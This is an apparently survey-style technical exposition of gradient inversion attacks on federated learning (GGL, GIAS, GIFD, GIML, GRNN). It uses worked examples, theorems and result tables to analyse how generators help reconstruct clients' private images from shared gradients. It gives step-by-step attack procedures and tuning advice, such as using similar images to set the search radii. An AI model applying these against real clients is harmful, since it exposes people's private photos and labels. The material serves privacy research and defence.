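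When GGL reconstructed a private ImageNet photograph of a person with a Bernese mountain dog, the result had no person in it. Li and colleagues explain that people are poorly represented in the Bernese mountain dog class, so the generator had little chance of producing one. An attacker who saw only the reconstruction would have no reason to suspect that anyone was missing. Diffusion models have the same weakness. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) describes poor results on poorly represented images as a limitation of every reconstruction method that uses a generative model, and adds that a diffusion model may invent details in the last steps of reconstruction.

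### A worked example with two pixels

Range and mismatch are easier to separate in a case small enough to solve by hand. Let the private image have two pixels, a white one and a mid-grey one:

x* = (1, 0.5)

The generator has one latent number and gives both pixels the same brightness, so G(z) = (z, z). Let the client's gradient be F(x) = (2x₁, x₂), which is twice as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. The server receives g = (2, 0.5). It could recover the image exactly by halving the first number, so any error must come from the generator or the search.

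The latent-vector attack minimises the squared distance between gradients:

(2z − 2)² + (z − 0.5)²

Setting the derivative, 10z − 9, to zero gives z = 0.9, so the attack returns (0.9, 0.9). The image in the generator's range that is nearest to the original minimises (z − 1)² + (z − 0.5)², which gives z = 0.75 and the image (0.75, 0.75). The table compares these two images and also includes a generator whose weights can change.

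| Image | Squared distance between gradients | Squared distance from x* |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9), the best gradient match | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| (0.75, 0.75), the nearest image in the range | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0.5), after changing the generator's weights | 0 | 0 |

Even the best choice of z leaves a squared error of 0.125, because the generator can only produce images whose pixels are all equal. The remaining 0.045 comes from mismatch, because the gradient-matching loss is lower for a less accurate image than for the closest one the generator can produce. A longer search would not help, because z = 0.9 is the global minimum of the loss.

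The last row uses a generator with one weight per pixel, G(z) = (w₁z, w₂z). In the original generator, both weights are 1. If z stays at 0.9 and gradient matching adjusts the weights instead, it reaches w₁ = 1.11 and w₂ = 0.56, and the output is exactly x*.

### Why the best match may not be the closest image

The mismatch in the example arises because the gradient counts an error in the first pixel more heavily than the same error in the second. Real client models do something similar. Close to the private image, the difference between two gradients is approximately

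F(x) − g ≈ A(x − x*)

where A is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the pixels. Gradient matching therefore measures pixel errors after A has stretched some of them and shrunk others. If the private image lies in the range, this may do no harm, because its error is zero however A weights it. If it lies outside, the search has to trade one error against another, and it gives way on those that barely affect the gradient. With F(x) = (2x₁, 0.1x₂) in the example, the attack would choose z = 0.999, which gets the first pixel almost right and makes the second nearly twice as bright as it should be.

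A theorem from compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns, shows when this trade-off stays under control. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, studied measurements of the form y = Ax* + η, where A is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers and η is noise. They searched a generator's latent vector for the image whose measurements best fit y, just as a latent-vector attack does with gradients. For a generator with ReLU activations, they proved that with enough measurements the result ẑ very probably satisfies

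‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 min_z ‖G(z) − x*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε

The first term is the distance from the private image to the generator's range, the second is the noise, and ε is the amount by which the optimiser missed the best possible fit. The number of measurements needed grows with the size of the latent vector and the depth of the generator, but only logarithmically with the number of pixels, which is the mathematical reason for using a generator. However, extra measurements cannot remove the first term.

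The factor of 6 does not carry over to federated learning, because a gradient is not a set of random linear measurements. The proof shows that a similar guarantee would require the measurements of any two substantially different images in the range to differ by at least some fraction γ of the distance between the images. The factor in front of the range error is then 4/γ + 1, which equals 6 when γ is 0.8 but 401 when γ is 0.01. If a client model gives similar gradients to very different images, γ is small, and an original near the range is not guaranteed to be recovered closely.

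Li and colleagues started from the latent vector that GGL had found, moved away from it in two directions, and plotted the gradient-matching loss and the LPIPS distance to the private image at each point. An attacker can see only the loss. It had several local minima, and its lowest point was not where the generated image looked most like the original.

They also tested whether the generator could have done better. GAN inversion searches the latent space for the closest match to a picture that the searcher already has, so it estimates the best image in the range. They drew a straight line in latent space from GGL's solution z₁ to the GAN inversion solution z₂,

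z(α) = (1 − α) z₁ + α z₂

and measured both quantities along it. GGL's end of the line had the lowest gradient-matching loss, while the other end had the better LPIPS score. So a more similar picture was available, and the search did not return it because its gradient matched less well. A longer search with the same objective would have had no reason to choose it. This is the two-pixel example on a large scale, although it rests on illustrations and not on an average over many images.

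Li and colleagues conclude that the mismatch does not protect privacy well enough, because the image with the best gradient match still reveals a considerable amount about the original. They also conclude that a defence could try to widen the mismatch by changing gradients so that the lowest loss no longer falls anywhere near the most similar images.

In GGL's other published failure, the main object in the reconstruction faced a different way from the one in the private photograph. Mismatch or an incomplete search may also explain this error. A generator that can draw an object facing one way can often draw it facing the other. If this generator could, the search failed to select an orientation that was within its range. Li and colleagues instead attribute the error to the limits of the generator's latent space, as they do with the missing person.

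### What a better generator would achieve

If the range is the problem, a generator that comes closer to the private image should give a closer reconstruction. Jeon and colleagues proved that it does, under certain conditions. Their Property 1 concerns a single image x* and a generator whose range comes within a distance ε of it. Let z* be any latent vector that achieves the lowest possible gradient-matching cost. Then there is a bound δ(ε) such that

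‖G(z*) − x*‖ ≤ δ(ε), and δ(ε) → 0 as ε → 0

The proof has three steps.

1. Some image in the range lies within ε of x*. Because the cost is continuous, this image costs almost as little as x* itself when ε is small.
2. The best latent vector costs no more than that image, so its cost is also close to the minimum.
3. Only x* has the minimum cost, and pixel values are confined to the interval from 0 to 1. An image with nearly the minimum cost must therefore be close to x*.

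The third step requires x* to be the unique minimiser, so the property excludes twin data, where two images share one gradient. It also does not extend directly to a batch, because reordering the images leaves the gradient unchanged. Jeon and colleagues assume a squared-error-type (ℓ2) distance between gradients to ensure a continuous cost, along with activation functions that have continuous derivatives, such as the sigmoid but not ReLU. Their main experiments used cosine distance, batches of four and a ResNet-18, which normally uses ReLU, so the property supports the method in principle but does not cover those results.

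It also assumes that the optimiser finds the global minimum, and it gives no rate. In the two-pixel example, the closest image the generator can produce is 0.35 from the private image, and the attack ends 0.41 away. With a less favourable client model, a generator might have to be extremely accurate to produce a good reconstruction.

Jeon and colleagues ran latent search for 1,500 steps, by which point it had stopped improving, and then switched to changing either the generator's weights or the pixels. Both reduced the loss further from the same starting point. This fits their view that the generator was the limiting factor, though a latent search stuck in a local minimum would produce the same result.

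The advantage of latent search over pixel search also depended on the type of image. It was slight on ImageNet but large on FFHQ, a collection of portraits. Portraits vary less, so a generator can come closer to any particular one. Latent search failed completely when Jeon and colleagues attacked portraits with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles.

### What the label supplies without the rest of the gradient

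The label can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Guo and colleagues examined this in a 2025 evaluation using 64 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA. The client model was usually a ResNet-18. For latent-vector optimisation, they ran GGL with a pretrained BigGAN and CMA-ES, and assumed the attacker already knew the correct labels.

They first varied the conditions that usually make an attack harder. The PSNR of a pixel-space attack on ImageNet fell from 15.75 dB on single images to 12.17 dB on batches of 64, but GGL's pictures looked equally good at both sizes. Their quality also didn't change with whether the client model was trained, whether several images in the batch shared a label, or whether the client took several local steps before reporting. This suggests that GGL wasn't relying on the details of each image's gradient, because averaging 64 gradients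 hides much of that detail and should have made the pictures worse.

Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the real gradient in GGL's objective with random Gaussian noise, kept the labels, and ran the attack as before. The attack still produced plausible images of the right class. They concluded that the label and the pretrained generator are crucial to GGL and that the gradient is less important.

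The noise contains no information about the private image, so the search ends at a more or less arbitrary latent vector. BigGAN turns almost any such vector into a convincing picture of the class it is given. If the label is "goldfish", the attacker gets a picture of a goldfish. A sharp picture of the right object is therefore no evidence that the attack has recovered anything beyond the label.

The test does not show that a real gradient adds nothing. Showing that would require checking whether pictures made from real gradients resemble their private images more closely than pictures made from noise do. Guo and colleagues judged the results mainly by eye, because they considered PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS unsuitable for an attack that recovers only the general subject. Those measures may be a poor guide to the quality of a single picture, but they could still have shown a difference between the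 two sets.

The label is still part of the leak, because a real attacker has to infer it from the same gradient. The noise in this experiment could not have supplied it. For a model that sorts scans by diagnosis, the label could be the most sensitive fact about the image. Guo and colleagues allow for this when they write that users can ignore the attack if they do not mind semantic leakage.

GGL's failure on CIFAR-100, where even the kind of object was wrong, has two possible causes. Guo and colleagues attribute it to BigGAN's training on ImageNet, whose pictures differ from those in CIFAR-100. That would be a problem of the generator's range. But the two datasets also have different classes, so a CIFAR-100 label cannot select what an ImageNet generator produces the way an ImageNet label can. The experiment changed both the pictures and the usefulness of the label, so it cannot separate their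 effects. It does show that the real gradient was not enough to make up for both changes.

### Measuring what the gradient adds

Privacy researchers have a general method for such cases that compares what the attacker could guess before and after seeing the data. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) defines leakage as the ratio between an attacker's chance of guessing the image with the gradient and the chance without it. If 1,000 images are equally likely beforehand, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the attacker guesses correctly half the time after seeing the gradient, the ratio is 500.

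The corresponding comparison for a latent-vector attack is a label-only baseline. The attacker gives the generator the correct label, draws latent vectors at random, and scores the resulting images against the private one. Only an improvement on these scores can count as evidence that the attack recovered information about the individual image. GAN inversion estimates the best score that the generator allows.

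In the two-pixel example, the squared error averages 0.417 if z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gradient matching reduces it to 0.17, and the best image in the generator's range has an error of 0.125. Gradient matching therefore closes about 85% of the gap between a random guess and the best possible output, which a reader could not work out from the 0.17 alone.

Without such a baseline, a generator can improve an attack's scores merely by producing realistic images. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that a diffusion model always draws its output from the distribution it has learned, and that this output is inherently closer to the original than an image full of noise. When GGL beats a pixel-space attack that returned coloured speckle, this effect probably explains part of its lead in LPIPS.

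Another option is to test whether the reconstruction identifies the right picture. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023), a reconstruction counts as a success only if it is closer to the true image than to every other image in a randomly chosen set. The experiment repeats this test with 1,000 different sets for each of 1,000 targets. For GGL, the set should contain only images of the target's class, so that knowing the label gives no advantage. An attack that had learned only the label would then pick the right image out of 100 about once in 100 tries.

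The GGL paper includes no such baseline, but some of its results come close to one. The strongest evidence that the gradient matters is that GGL's CelebA faces resemble the private photographs. The label gave only the person's gender, which might explain some of the resemblance in hairstyle but gives almost no information about which way the person is facing or the colour of the wall behind them. That information must have come from the rest of the gradient, unless the published examples matched by unusual luck.

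For ImageNet, the comparison of optimisers by Li and colleagues can serve as a baseline, although it was not designed as one. Adam recovered only the class, while CMA-ES scored much better with the same label and generator. Since only the search differed, the gain suggests that CMA-ES extracted something from the gradient that Adam missed. The baseline is imperfect because a failed Adam run may end at a distorted picture that scores worse than a random picture of the class would. The gradient could therefore contribute much less than the gap implies.

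Together with the noise test, these results suggest that GGL does use the gradient, mainly to choose among broad features such as pose, colour and composition. How much of the reconstruction these features account for has not been measured.

### Letting the generator change

These limits come from holding the generator fixed and adjusting only a small latent vector, so they do not apply to every attack that uses a generator. In the two-pixel example, adjusting two weights was enough to reach the private image, and real generators have millions of weights. Jeon and colleagues adjust the weights after the latent search, while Fang and colleagues search the generator's inner layers. Both approaches can reach images outside the generator's original range, but they still need suitable training data. Bouros and Liavas (2026) note in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*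 that searching the inner layers works better on unfamiliar images but still requires a pretrained GAN that is useful for the kind of image under attack.

Widening the generator's range also weakens the protection against false solutions. In the two-pixel example, the gradient determined the image completely, so a perfect match had to be the original. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* describes a case where the gradient does not fully determine the image. The client fine-tunes a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, and shares gradients for only a small set of added weights. Even with adjustable generator weights, the attack produced different pictures from different starting points. Their gradients were nearly identical, and some of the pictures had patches in the wrong places. A generator flexible enough to produce the private image may also be able to produce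 these alternatives, and the attacker must then rely on the gradient to tell them apart.

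## Searching a pretrained generator's inner features and weights

GIAS and GIFD both begin with a latent search and then look for images that the fixed generator could not have produced. GIAS (gradient inversion in alternative spaces; Jeon et al., 2021) does this by adjusting the generator's weights w. GIFD (gradient inversion over feature domains; Fang et al., 2023) keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the values passed from one layer of the generator to the next.

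### Tuning a separate copy of the weights for each image

For a batch of B images, GIAS works as follows.

1. Draw one latent vector per image, z_1 to z_B, and adjust them together to bring the average gradient of the B generated images as close as possible to g.
2. Fix these latent vectors and make B copies of the generator, all with the pretrained weights w.
3. Adjust the weights of every copy to reduce the mismatch further.
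4. Return the image that each copy produces from its own latent vector.

Step 3 solves

min over w_1, …, w_B of D((1/B) Σ_j F(G(z_j; w_j)), g)

where G(z_j; w_j) is the image from the jth copy. Each image gets its own copy because a correction that one picture needs may spoil another. A copy has to produce only one picture, so it does not matter if the adjustment ruins it for every other purpose.

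The idea comes from photo editing. David Bau and colleagues found the latent vector that came closest to reproducing a single photograph, then slightly adjusted the generator to fit that photograph better. They could compare the result with the photograph itself, but a server running GIAS has only the gradient.

### Why the latent search comes first

Jeon and colleagues put the latent search first so that the attack uses as much as possible of what the generator learned in training before changing the generator. To see what could go wrong in the opposite order, suppose the gradient reveals only the sum of two pixel values, and the private image is (1, 0.5), so the sum is 1.5. The generator is G(z) = (w₁z, w₂z), with pretrained weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.6 because the second pixel in its training pictures was usually about 60% as bright as the first.

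A latent search reaches the right sum at z = 0.94 and returns (0.94, 0.56), which is close to the original. If the attacker instead draws z = 0.1 at random and adjusts the weights, gradient descent raises both weights by 6.7, because they affect the sum equally. The output is (0.77, 0.73).

Both images match the gradient perfectly. But starting with the weights erased nearly all of the brightness difference the generator had learned, so the squared error is 0.106 instead of 0.008. The order matters here because more than one image matches the gradient. If the gradient fixed both pixels, either order could end at the original.

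Jeon and colleagues expected a similar loss if the attacker searched z and w at the same time. Their published comparison varies what follows the latent search but includes no run that reverses the order or searches both together, so it does not test this expectation directly.

### What each search space contributes

Jeon and colleagues compared the search spaces by attacking ImageNet pictures at 64 × 64 pixels in batches of four. The client model was an untrained ResNet-18, and the generator was a StyleGAN2 trained on ImageNet. All attacks used cosine distance and a total variation penalty. The team ran each attack four times, kept the result with the lowest loss, and averaged the scores over ten samples.

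| What the attacker adjusts | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.78 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Latent vector only | 14.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Weights only, starting from random values | 14.70 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Latent vector, then weights (GIAS) | 15.58 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

GIAS scores best on every measure, but the ranking of the other three methods depends on the measure. Adjusting only the weights of an untrained generator gives the second-best PSNR and the worst LPIPS. Adjusting only the latent vector of a trained generator gives a lower PSNR but a much better LPIPS. This is probably because a blurred picture with the right colours in the right places has a fairly small pixel error but doesn't look like a photograph, whereas a trained generator produces convincing detail that may be in the wrong place. GIAS gets realistic detail from the latent search, then adjusts the weights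 to correct it.

The gains are modest in absolute terms. At 15.58 dB, a pixel is typically off by about 17% of the brightness range, compared with 20% for the pixel search. The other three rows differ from one another by even less, and ten samples are too few to rank them reliably. GIAS's advantage was clearer for the best image in each batch than for the average one. Jeon and colleagues consider the best image the better measure of the privacy threat, since a client is harmed if even one photograph leaks.

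They found that the images looked less natural when they followed the latent search with a search over pixels instead of weights. They suggest that the generator's architecture itself favours natural-looking images, whatever its weights. A weight search still produces images through that architecture, which a pixel search bypasses.

A comparison with GradInversion, an earlier pixel-space attack, also shows how much the generator helps. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their mean and variance over the batch, and in some federated systems the clients report these statistics to the server. GradInversion penalises candidate images whose statistics differ from the reported ones. Given the exact statistics of the private batch, it reached a PSNR of 15.52 dB and an LPIPS of 0.36. GIAS had about the same PSNR and a better LPIPS without these statistics,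 and adding them improved its results to 16.31 dB and 0.29.

The generator therefore compensated for missing information about the private batch, even though it contains only general information about ImageNet. However, Jeon and colleagues cautioned that their version of GradInversion left out one of the original's penalties and might be imperfect.

### Searching between the layers

GIAS has to adjust an entire generator for every image. GIFD avoids this by changing what flows through the generator instead of the generator itself. Fang and colleagues cut the generator into consecutive blocks, G_0 to G_N, so that

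G(z) = G_N(…G_1(G_0(z))…)

Let h_i, a long list of numbers called features, be the input to block G_i. In ordinary use, the earlier blocks compute h_i from a latent vector, so it takes only a small part of its possible values. If the attacker sets h_i directly, the remaining blocks can produce images that no latent vector would produce. The attack runs in these steps.

1. Search the latent vector z, and record the image and its matching loss.
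2. Pass the best z through G_0 to obtain a starting value for h_1.
3. Discard G_0 and adjust h_1 so that the image from the remaining blocks matches the gradient better, without letting h_1 move too far from its starting value. Record the new image and its loss.
4. Pass the best h_1 through G_1 to obtain a starting value for h_2, and repeat the search there.
5. Continue up to a chosen block K, and return the recorded image with the lowest matching loss.

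Fang and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations of Adam on each set of features. They took the layer-by-layer search from compressed sensing, where Giannis Daras and colleagues introduced it in 2021.

The limit in step 3 is an ℓ1 ball, the set of all features h that satisfy

Σ_j |h_j − h_j⁰| ≤ r

where h⁰ is the starting value and r is the radius. The radius is a budget for the total change. With r = 2,000, the search could move 2,000 features by 1 each, or 20,000 features by 0.1 each. Whenever an update exceeds the budget, the attack replaces it with the nearest point inside the ball. For a ball of this shape, that replacement cancels the smallest changes altogether and shrinks the others, so the search spends its budget on the features that matter most.

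The two-pixel example from the previous section shows the effect of the radius. The private image was (1, 0.5), and the latent search ended at (0.9, 0.9) because the generator gave both pixels the same brightness. Suppose the generator's first block copies z into two features and its second block turns each feature into a pixel.

To get from (0.9, 0.9) to the private image, the features must change by 0.1 and 0.4, a total of 0.5, so a search with a radius of 0.5 or more reaches it exactly. A more limited search can still remove most of the error. With a radius of 0.3, the search stops at (0.96, 0.66), and the squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.027.

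A large radius is safe in that example only because the gradient identifies the image completely. Fang and colleagues used a larger radius for later blocks than for earlier ones, following a theoretical result from the compressed-sensing work. For BigGAN, the radius grew from 2,000 at the first set of features to 6,000 at the ninth. StyleGAN2 also takes random noise and a latent vector at many of its layers, so they searched these inputs too, each within its own ball.

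Fang and colleagues measured what each part of the method adds by switching the parts on one at a time. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Version | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search only | 13.95 | 0.34 |
| With inner features, no ball, output from the last block searched | 18.65 | 0.23 |
| With the output chosen by lowest loss | 19.47 | 0.19 |
| With the ℓ1 ball as well (full GIFD) | 20.05 | 0.16 |

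Searching the inner features accounts for 4.7 of the 6.1 dB. The ball and the choice of output matter more for realism. On faces, searching the features without either safeguard raised the PSNR from 16.99 to 20.25 dB but slightly worsened the LPIPS, from 0.135 to 0.146. The full method improved both measures, to 21.34 dB and 0.102. Without the safeguards, the search reduced pixel errors but made faces look less natural, a milder form of the trade-off seen with untrained weights in the GIAS comparison.

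### Choosing the last block to search

The attacker must also choose K, the last set of features to search. Fang and colleagues describe this as a choice between under-fitting and over-fitting. If K is small, the search covers only the first few sets of features, and the generator still cannot express the details of the private image. If K is large, the search moves close to the output, where the few remaining blocks do little to keep the image natural. The matching loss keeps falling, but the image moves away from the original. With no blocks left, the attacker would be searching pixels directly.

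They divide BigGAN's inner features into 12 sets and StyleGAN2's into seven. Average PSNR was highest when they stopped the search after the ninth set in BigGAN and the fourth in StyleGAN2. They chose these stopping points using images not used in the main tests.

Step 5 cannot replace this choice, because it selects the image with the lowest matching loss, and over-fitted images also have a low loss. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a lower loss does not always mean a better picture, though selecting by loss still worked better than always taking the output of one fixed block.

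An attacker cannot measure PSNR on a private image, but a server that holds similar pictures can compute their gradients on the client model, run the attack on those gradients, and use the results to tune K and the radii. These settings may work less well on the private images if the server's pictures are a poor match.

### How close the wider search comes

In the main comparison, Fang and colleagues attacked single 64 × 64 pixel images, with an untrained ResNet-18 as the client model. They used BigGAN for ImageNet and StyleGAN2 for FFHQ portraits, and took every thousandth image from each validation set. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, then LPIPS.

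| Attack | What it searches | ImageNet | FFHQ faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGL | Latent vector | 13.39 / 0.37 | 15.13 / 0.20 |
| *Inverting Gradients* | Pixels | 17.08 / 0.31 | 15.35 / 0.42 |
| GIAS | Latent vector, then weights | 17.49 / 0.25 | 20.18 / 0.13 |
| GIFD | Latent vector, then inner features | 20.05 / 0.16 | 21.34 / 0.10 |

On ImageNet, GGL's latent search did worse than a pixel search with no generator. GIAS beat the pixel search by only 0.4 dB in average PSNR, and its mean squared error was slightly higher (0.0236 against 0.0223). This suggests that GIAS did better on most images but failed badly on a few. On faces, GIAS beat the pixel search by almost 5 dB.

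Fang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: ImageNet pictures vary more than portraits, and BigGAN has so many weights that they are hard to search. GIFD adjusts far fewer numbers, which may be why it did well with both generators.

GIFD also converged faster than GIAS, taking 908 seconds on batches of four compared with 1,361. *Inverting Gradients* took only 727 seconds, but its PSNR was more than 4 dB below GIFD's. Speed matters little to a server that has stored the gradient and the model weights, because it can run the attack at any time.

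Fang and colleagues call GIFD's results pixel-level reconstruction. At 20 dB the copies are visibly imperfect, but they approximate the private picture, not just its subject. The test conditions were easy, with small single images and an untrained client model, so the scores measure what the wider search can recover when the gradient is informative.

Guo and colleagues reached a much less worrying conclusion in 2025, partly because of how they classified these attacks. They grouped GIAS and GIFD with GGL as latent-vector optimisation, and wrote that a fixed generator limits all such attacks to semantically similar images. This is true of GGL, but GIAS changes the generator's weights, and GIFD, though it keeps them fixed, searches well beyond the latent vector.

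Guo and colleagues tested only GGL from this class of attacks. They concluded that such attacks achieve only semantic recovery and pose little threat, but GGL is the weakest of the three and scored 6.7 dB below GIFD on the ImageNet pictures above.

Their main evidence against GGL was that its output barely depended on the gradient. GIFD's output seems to depend on it more. When Fang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet attack on five client architectures, GGL's PSNR stayed between 13.3 and 14.4 dB, while GIFD's ranged from 16.0 to 25.6 dB. Pixel search and GIAS varied much as GIFD did. An attack that used little more than the label from the gradient would not be expected to vary so much with the client's architecture.

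The other objection that Guo and colleagues raise, the need for a suitable pretrained generator, does apply to GIAS and GIFD.

### Pictures unlike the generator's training data

Fang and colleagues tested how far that need extends by attacking paintings, photographs and cartoons from PACS, a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in different styles. For each style, they used 15 pictures of guitars, elephants and horses with BigGAN, and 15 pictures cropped to faces with StyleGAN2. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

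| Pictures | *Inverting Gradients* | GGL | GIAS | GIFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, paintings | 18.35 | 12.80 | 17.28 | 19.33 |
| Objects, photographs | 15.66 | 12.92 | 20.45 | 21.93 |
| Objects, cartoons | 15.88 | 11.03 | 19.02 | 22.81 |
| Faces, paintings | 15.90 | 14.28 | 18.46 | 19.88 |
| Faces, photographs | 17.74 | 15.50 | 19.68 | 21.40 |
| Faces, cartoons | 14.70 | 12.36 | 15.38 | 17.40 |

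GIFD had the highest score in every row, and GGL the lowest. On paintings of objects, the generator made GIAS worse than a plain pixel search. Fang and colleagues think that GGL and GIAS keep more of what the generator learned from photographs, which hinders them when the private picture is not a photograph. The generator still helped GIFD on these paintings, but GIFD beat the pixel search by only 1 dB, compared with more than 6 dB on photographs of objects.

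With only 15 pictures in each row, small differences in score mean little. Scores in different rows are also hard to compare, since some pictures are easier to reconstruct than others. The high score for cartoons of objects therefore does not show that BigGAN suits cartoons better than photographs.

The test changed the style of the images but not their classes. Fang and colleagues assumed that the clients and the generator shared the same labels, so the attacker could still use BigGAN to generate an elephant. Images are harder to recover when the generator lacks the client's classes, and this mismatch may have contributed to GGL's failure on CIFAR-100.

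In *Enhancing Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning via Hierarchical Feature Optimization* (April 2026), an extended version of GIFD, Fang, Yu and colleagues call this case label inconsistency and propose a label-mapping technique for it. The core of the attack is unchanged, with the same progression from the latent vector to the inner features and the same ℓ1 ball.

In the 2026 paper, Fang and colleagues report the same main scores for GIFD as in 2023 (20.05 dB on ImageNet and 21.34 dB on FFHQ). They also report 20.37 dB on a further FFHQ test. The extension lets GIFD attack a wider range of clients but does not make its reconstructions more accurate in the original setting.

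### Learning the generator from the clients' gradients

All of these attacks assume that the server already has a generator trained on images similar to the private data. Jeon and colleagues also asked whether a server without a generator could train one from the gradients alone. A server receives gradients from many clients over many rounds, and if the clients hold similar pictures, each gradient contains a little information about what those pictures look like.

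Their method, GIML (gradient inversion to meta-learn), treats the inversion of each gradient as a task in meta-learning, which uses many related tasks to find a good starting point for new ones. The server stores every gradient g_i it receives, along with the client-model weights θ_i that produced it. It starts with a generator with random weights w and repeats these steps.

1. Pick several stored gradients at random.
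2. For each one, search for the latent vectors whose generated images best match it, using the current generator.
3. Fix these latent vectors and take a few gradient steps on a single shared set of generator weights, so as to reduce the total mismatch over all the chosen gradients. Call the result w′.
4. Move the generator part of the way towards w′, by setting w ← (1 − β)w + βw′, where β lies between 0 and 1.

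Step 2 penalizes the length of each latent vector, because the search easily diverges when the generator is untrained. Step 3 is the main difference from GIAS, which fits a separate copy of the weights to each image to match it as closely as possible. In GIML, all the images share one set of weights, so the weights can improve only by capturing what the images have in common. After training, the server uses the finished generator to run GIAS on any gradient it chooses to invert.

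The server never needs a real image. Earlier attacks had also trained GANs during federated learning, but Jeon and colleagues note that these needed some auxiliary data. One, by Zhibo Wang and colleagues, reconstructed images from gradients and then trained its GAN on them, so a failed reconstruction also spoiled that step of the training. GIML trains on the gradients directly, without intermediate images.

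In the experiment, 200 simulated clients held FFHQ portraits at 32 × 32 pixels, and each reported a gradient in four rounds. The generator was a DCGAN, and its output for arbitrary latent vectors looked more like human faces as training went on. Jeon and colleagues then tried to reconstruct portraits from gradients with 95% of the entries removed, comparing three methods: GIAS with the GIML generator, GIAS with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, and a weight search that started from an untrained generator.

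The GIML generator gave the highest PSNR and the fastest convergence, but adjusting the weights was necessary even with this generator. The CIFAR-10 generator allowed some recovery only when its weights were adjusted.

Fang and colleagues doubt that GIML solves the problem of unfamiliar data. They point out that its experiments assume known labels and go no higher than 32 × 32 pixels, and that the improvement was limited. Testing on portraits also favours GIML, because faces have so much in common. If clients' photographs were varied, the shared weights would have much less to capture.

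Several gradients can help in another way if they come from the same images. Jeon and colleagues simulated a client that held eight images and computed each gradient on four of them, chosen at random. They searched for images that matched all the gradients at once, and the reconstructions improved with each added gradient until they were essentially perfect. This happened both when the client model trained normally and when they reset it to new random weights at each step, though the gain was smaller with normal training because the weights change slowly. The attacker must know which images contributed to which gradient, which a server ordinarily does not.

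Both methods need related gradients, either from many clients with similar pictures or from one client that uses the same pictures repeatedly. A server with only one gradient and no suitable generator cannot use either method, and would have to start with random generator weights.

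## Fitting an untrained generator's weights to one gradient

A server with one gradient and no pictures to train on can still use a generator. It takes a convolutional network with random weights w, draws one random latent vector z₀, and solves

min over w of D(F(G(z₀; w)), g)

The latent vector z₀ stays fixed during the search. Afterwards, the server keeps the image G(z₀; w) and can discard the network. GIAS also fits weights to a gradient, but it starts from weights trained on real photographs. Random weights hold no information about photographs, so only the network's structure can favour one image over another when both match the gradient.

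Fitting the generator's weights helps the attacker because of the order in which the network learns to produce image features, even though it can involve more unknowns than a pixel-space attack. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has 393,216 pixel values, while the generator may have millions of weights.

### Why an untrained network favours natural images

In 2018, Dmitry Ulyanov, Andrea Vedaldi and Victor Lempitsky fitted a convolutional network, starting from random weights, to a single noisy photograph. Its output resembled a clean photograph before it reproduced the noise, although the network had not been trained on any other picture. They named this effect the deep image prior.

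The formula Δx ≈ −η J Jᵀ ∇ₓL from latent-vector search still approximates how the image changes in a small step, but J now holds the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the weights. J has millions of columns instead of 128, so it need not rule out any direction of change, but the image still moves much faster in some directions than in others. A convolutional generator enlarges a small grid of features and applies the same filters at every position, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together and broad shapes form faster than random speckle.

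Suppose each step removes 10% of the remaining error in a broad shape but only 0.1% of that in the speckle. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the shape's error and 95% of the speckle's remain. After 5,000 steps, the network has fitted both. The preference for natural images therefore comes from fitting broad shapes before speckle, and it weakens as the search goes on.

### GRNN: generating the image and the label together

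*GRNN* (Ren, Deng and Xie, 2022) used an untrained generator that also produces the label, so the attack does not need the sign rule. One random vector feeds two branches. The image branch turns it into 4 × 4 feature maps and passes them through blocks that each double the width and height. Three blocks give a 32 × 32 image and six give 256 × 256. The label branch is a single fully connected layer followed by a softmax.

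The attack minimises

MSE(ĝ, g) + WD(ĝ, g) + α TV(x̂)

Here x̂ is the generated image and ĝ is the gradient it produces with the generated label. MSE is the mean squared error between the two gradients. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of values would have to move to become another. TV is the total variation penalty, whose weight α was 0.001 when the client used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and 0.000001 when it used ResNet-18. The training loop runs as follows.

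1. Draw the random vector and keep it fixed.
2. Generate an image and a label.
3. Run them through the client model and compute the gradient ĝ.
4. Compute the loss and differentiate it with respect to the weights of both branches.
5. Update the weights and return to step 2.

On batches of 32, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* reached a lower gradient error than GRNN but produced worse images and failed to recover the originals. Ren and colleagues also noticed that GRNN settled the overall appearance first and then filled in details, while *Deep Leakage from Gradients* worked pixel by pixel. Both observations fit the deep image prior.

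In the GRNN experiments, an attack counted as a success if a person could recognise the recovered picture. With a LeNet client, GRNN succeeded on handwritten digits in batches of up to 256, while the pixel search succeeded only up to 8. On CIFAR-100 and on LFW, a collection of face photographs, the pixel search worked only on single images. GRNN's limits on these datasets were 64 and 128, but the paper's text and table differ on which limit belongs to which dataset.

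A ResNet-18 client was harder to attack. GRNN recovered batches of 16 digits but only single faces. For CIFAR-100, it failed at batches of 8 in one table but succeeded at 32 in another. At a higher resolution of 64 × 64, batches of 8 still worked, but at 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 only single images did. The paper's headline limits of 256 images and 256 × 256 pixels were therefore never reached together. The large test images were CIFAR-100 images enlarged from 32 × 32, so they contained no more detail than the small ones.

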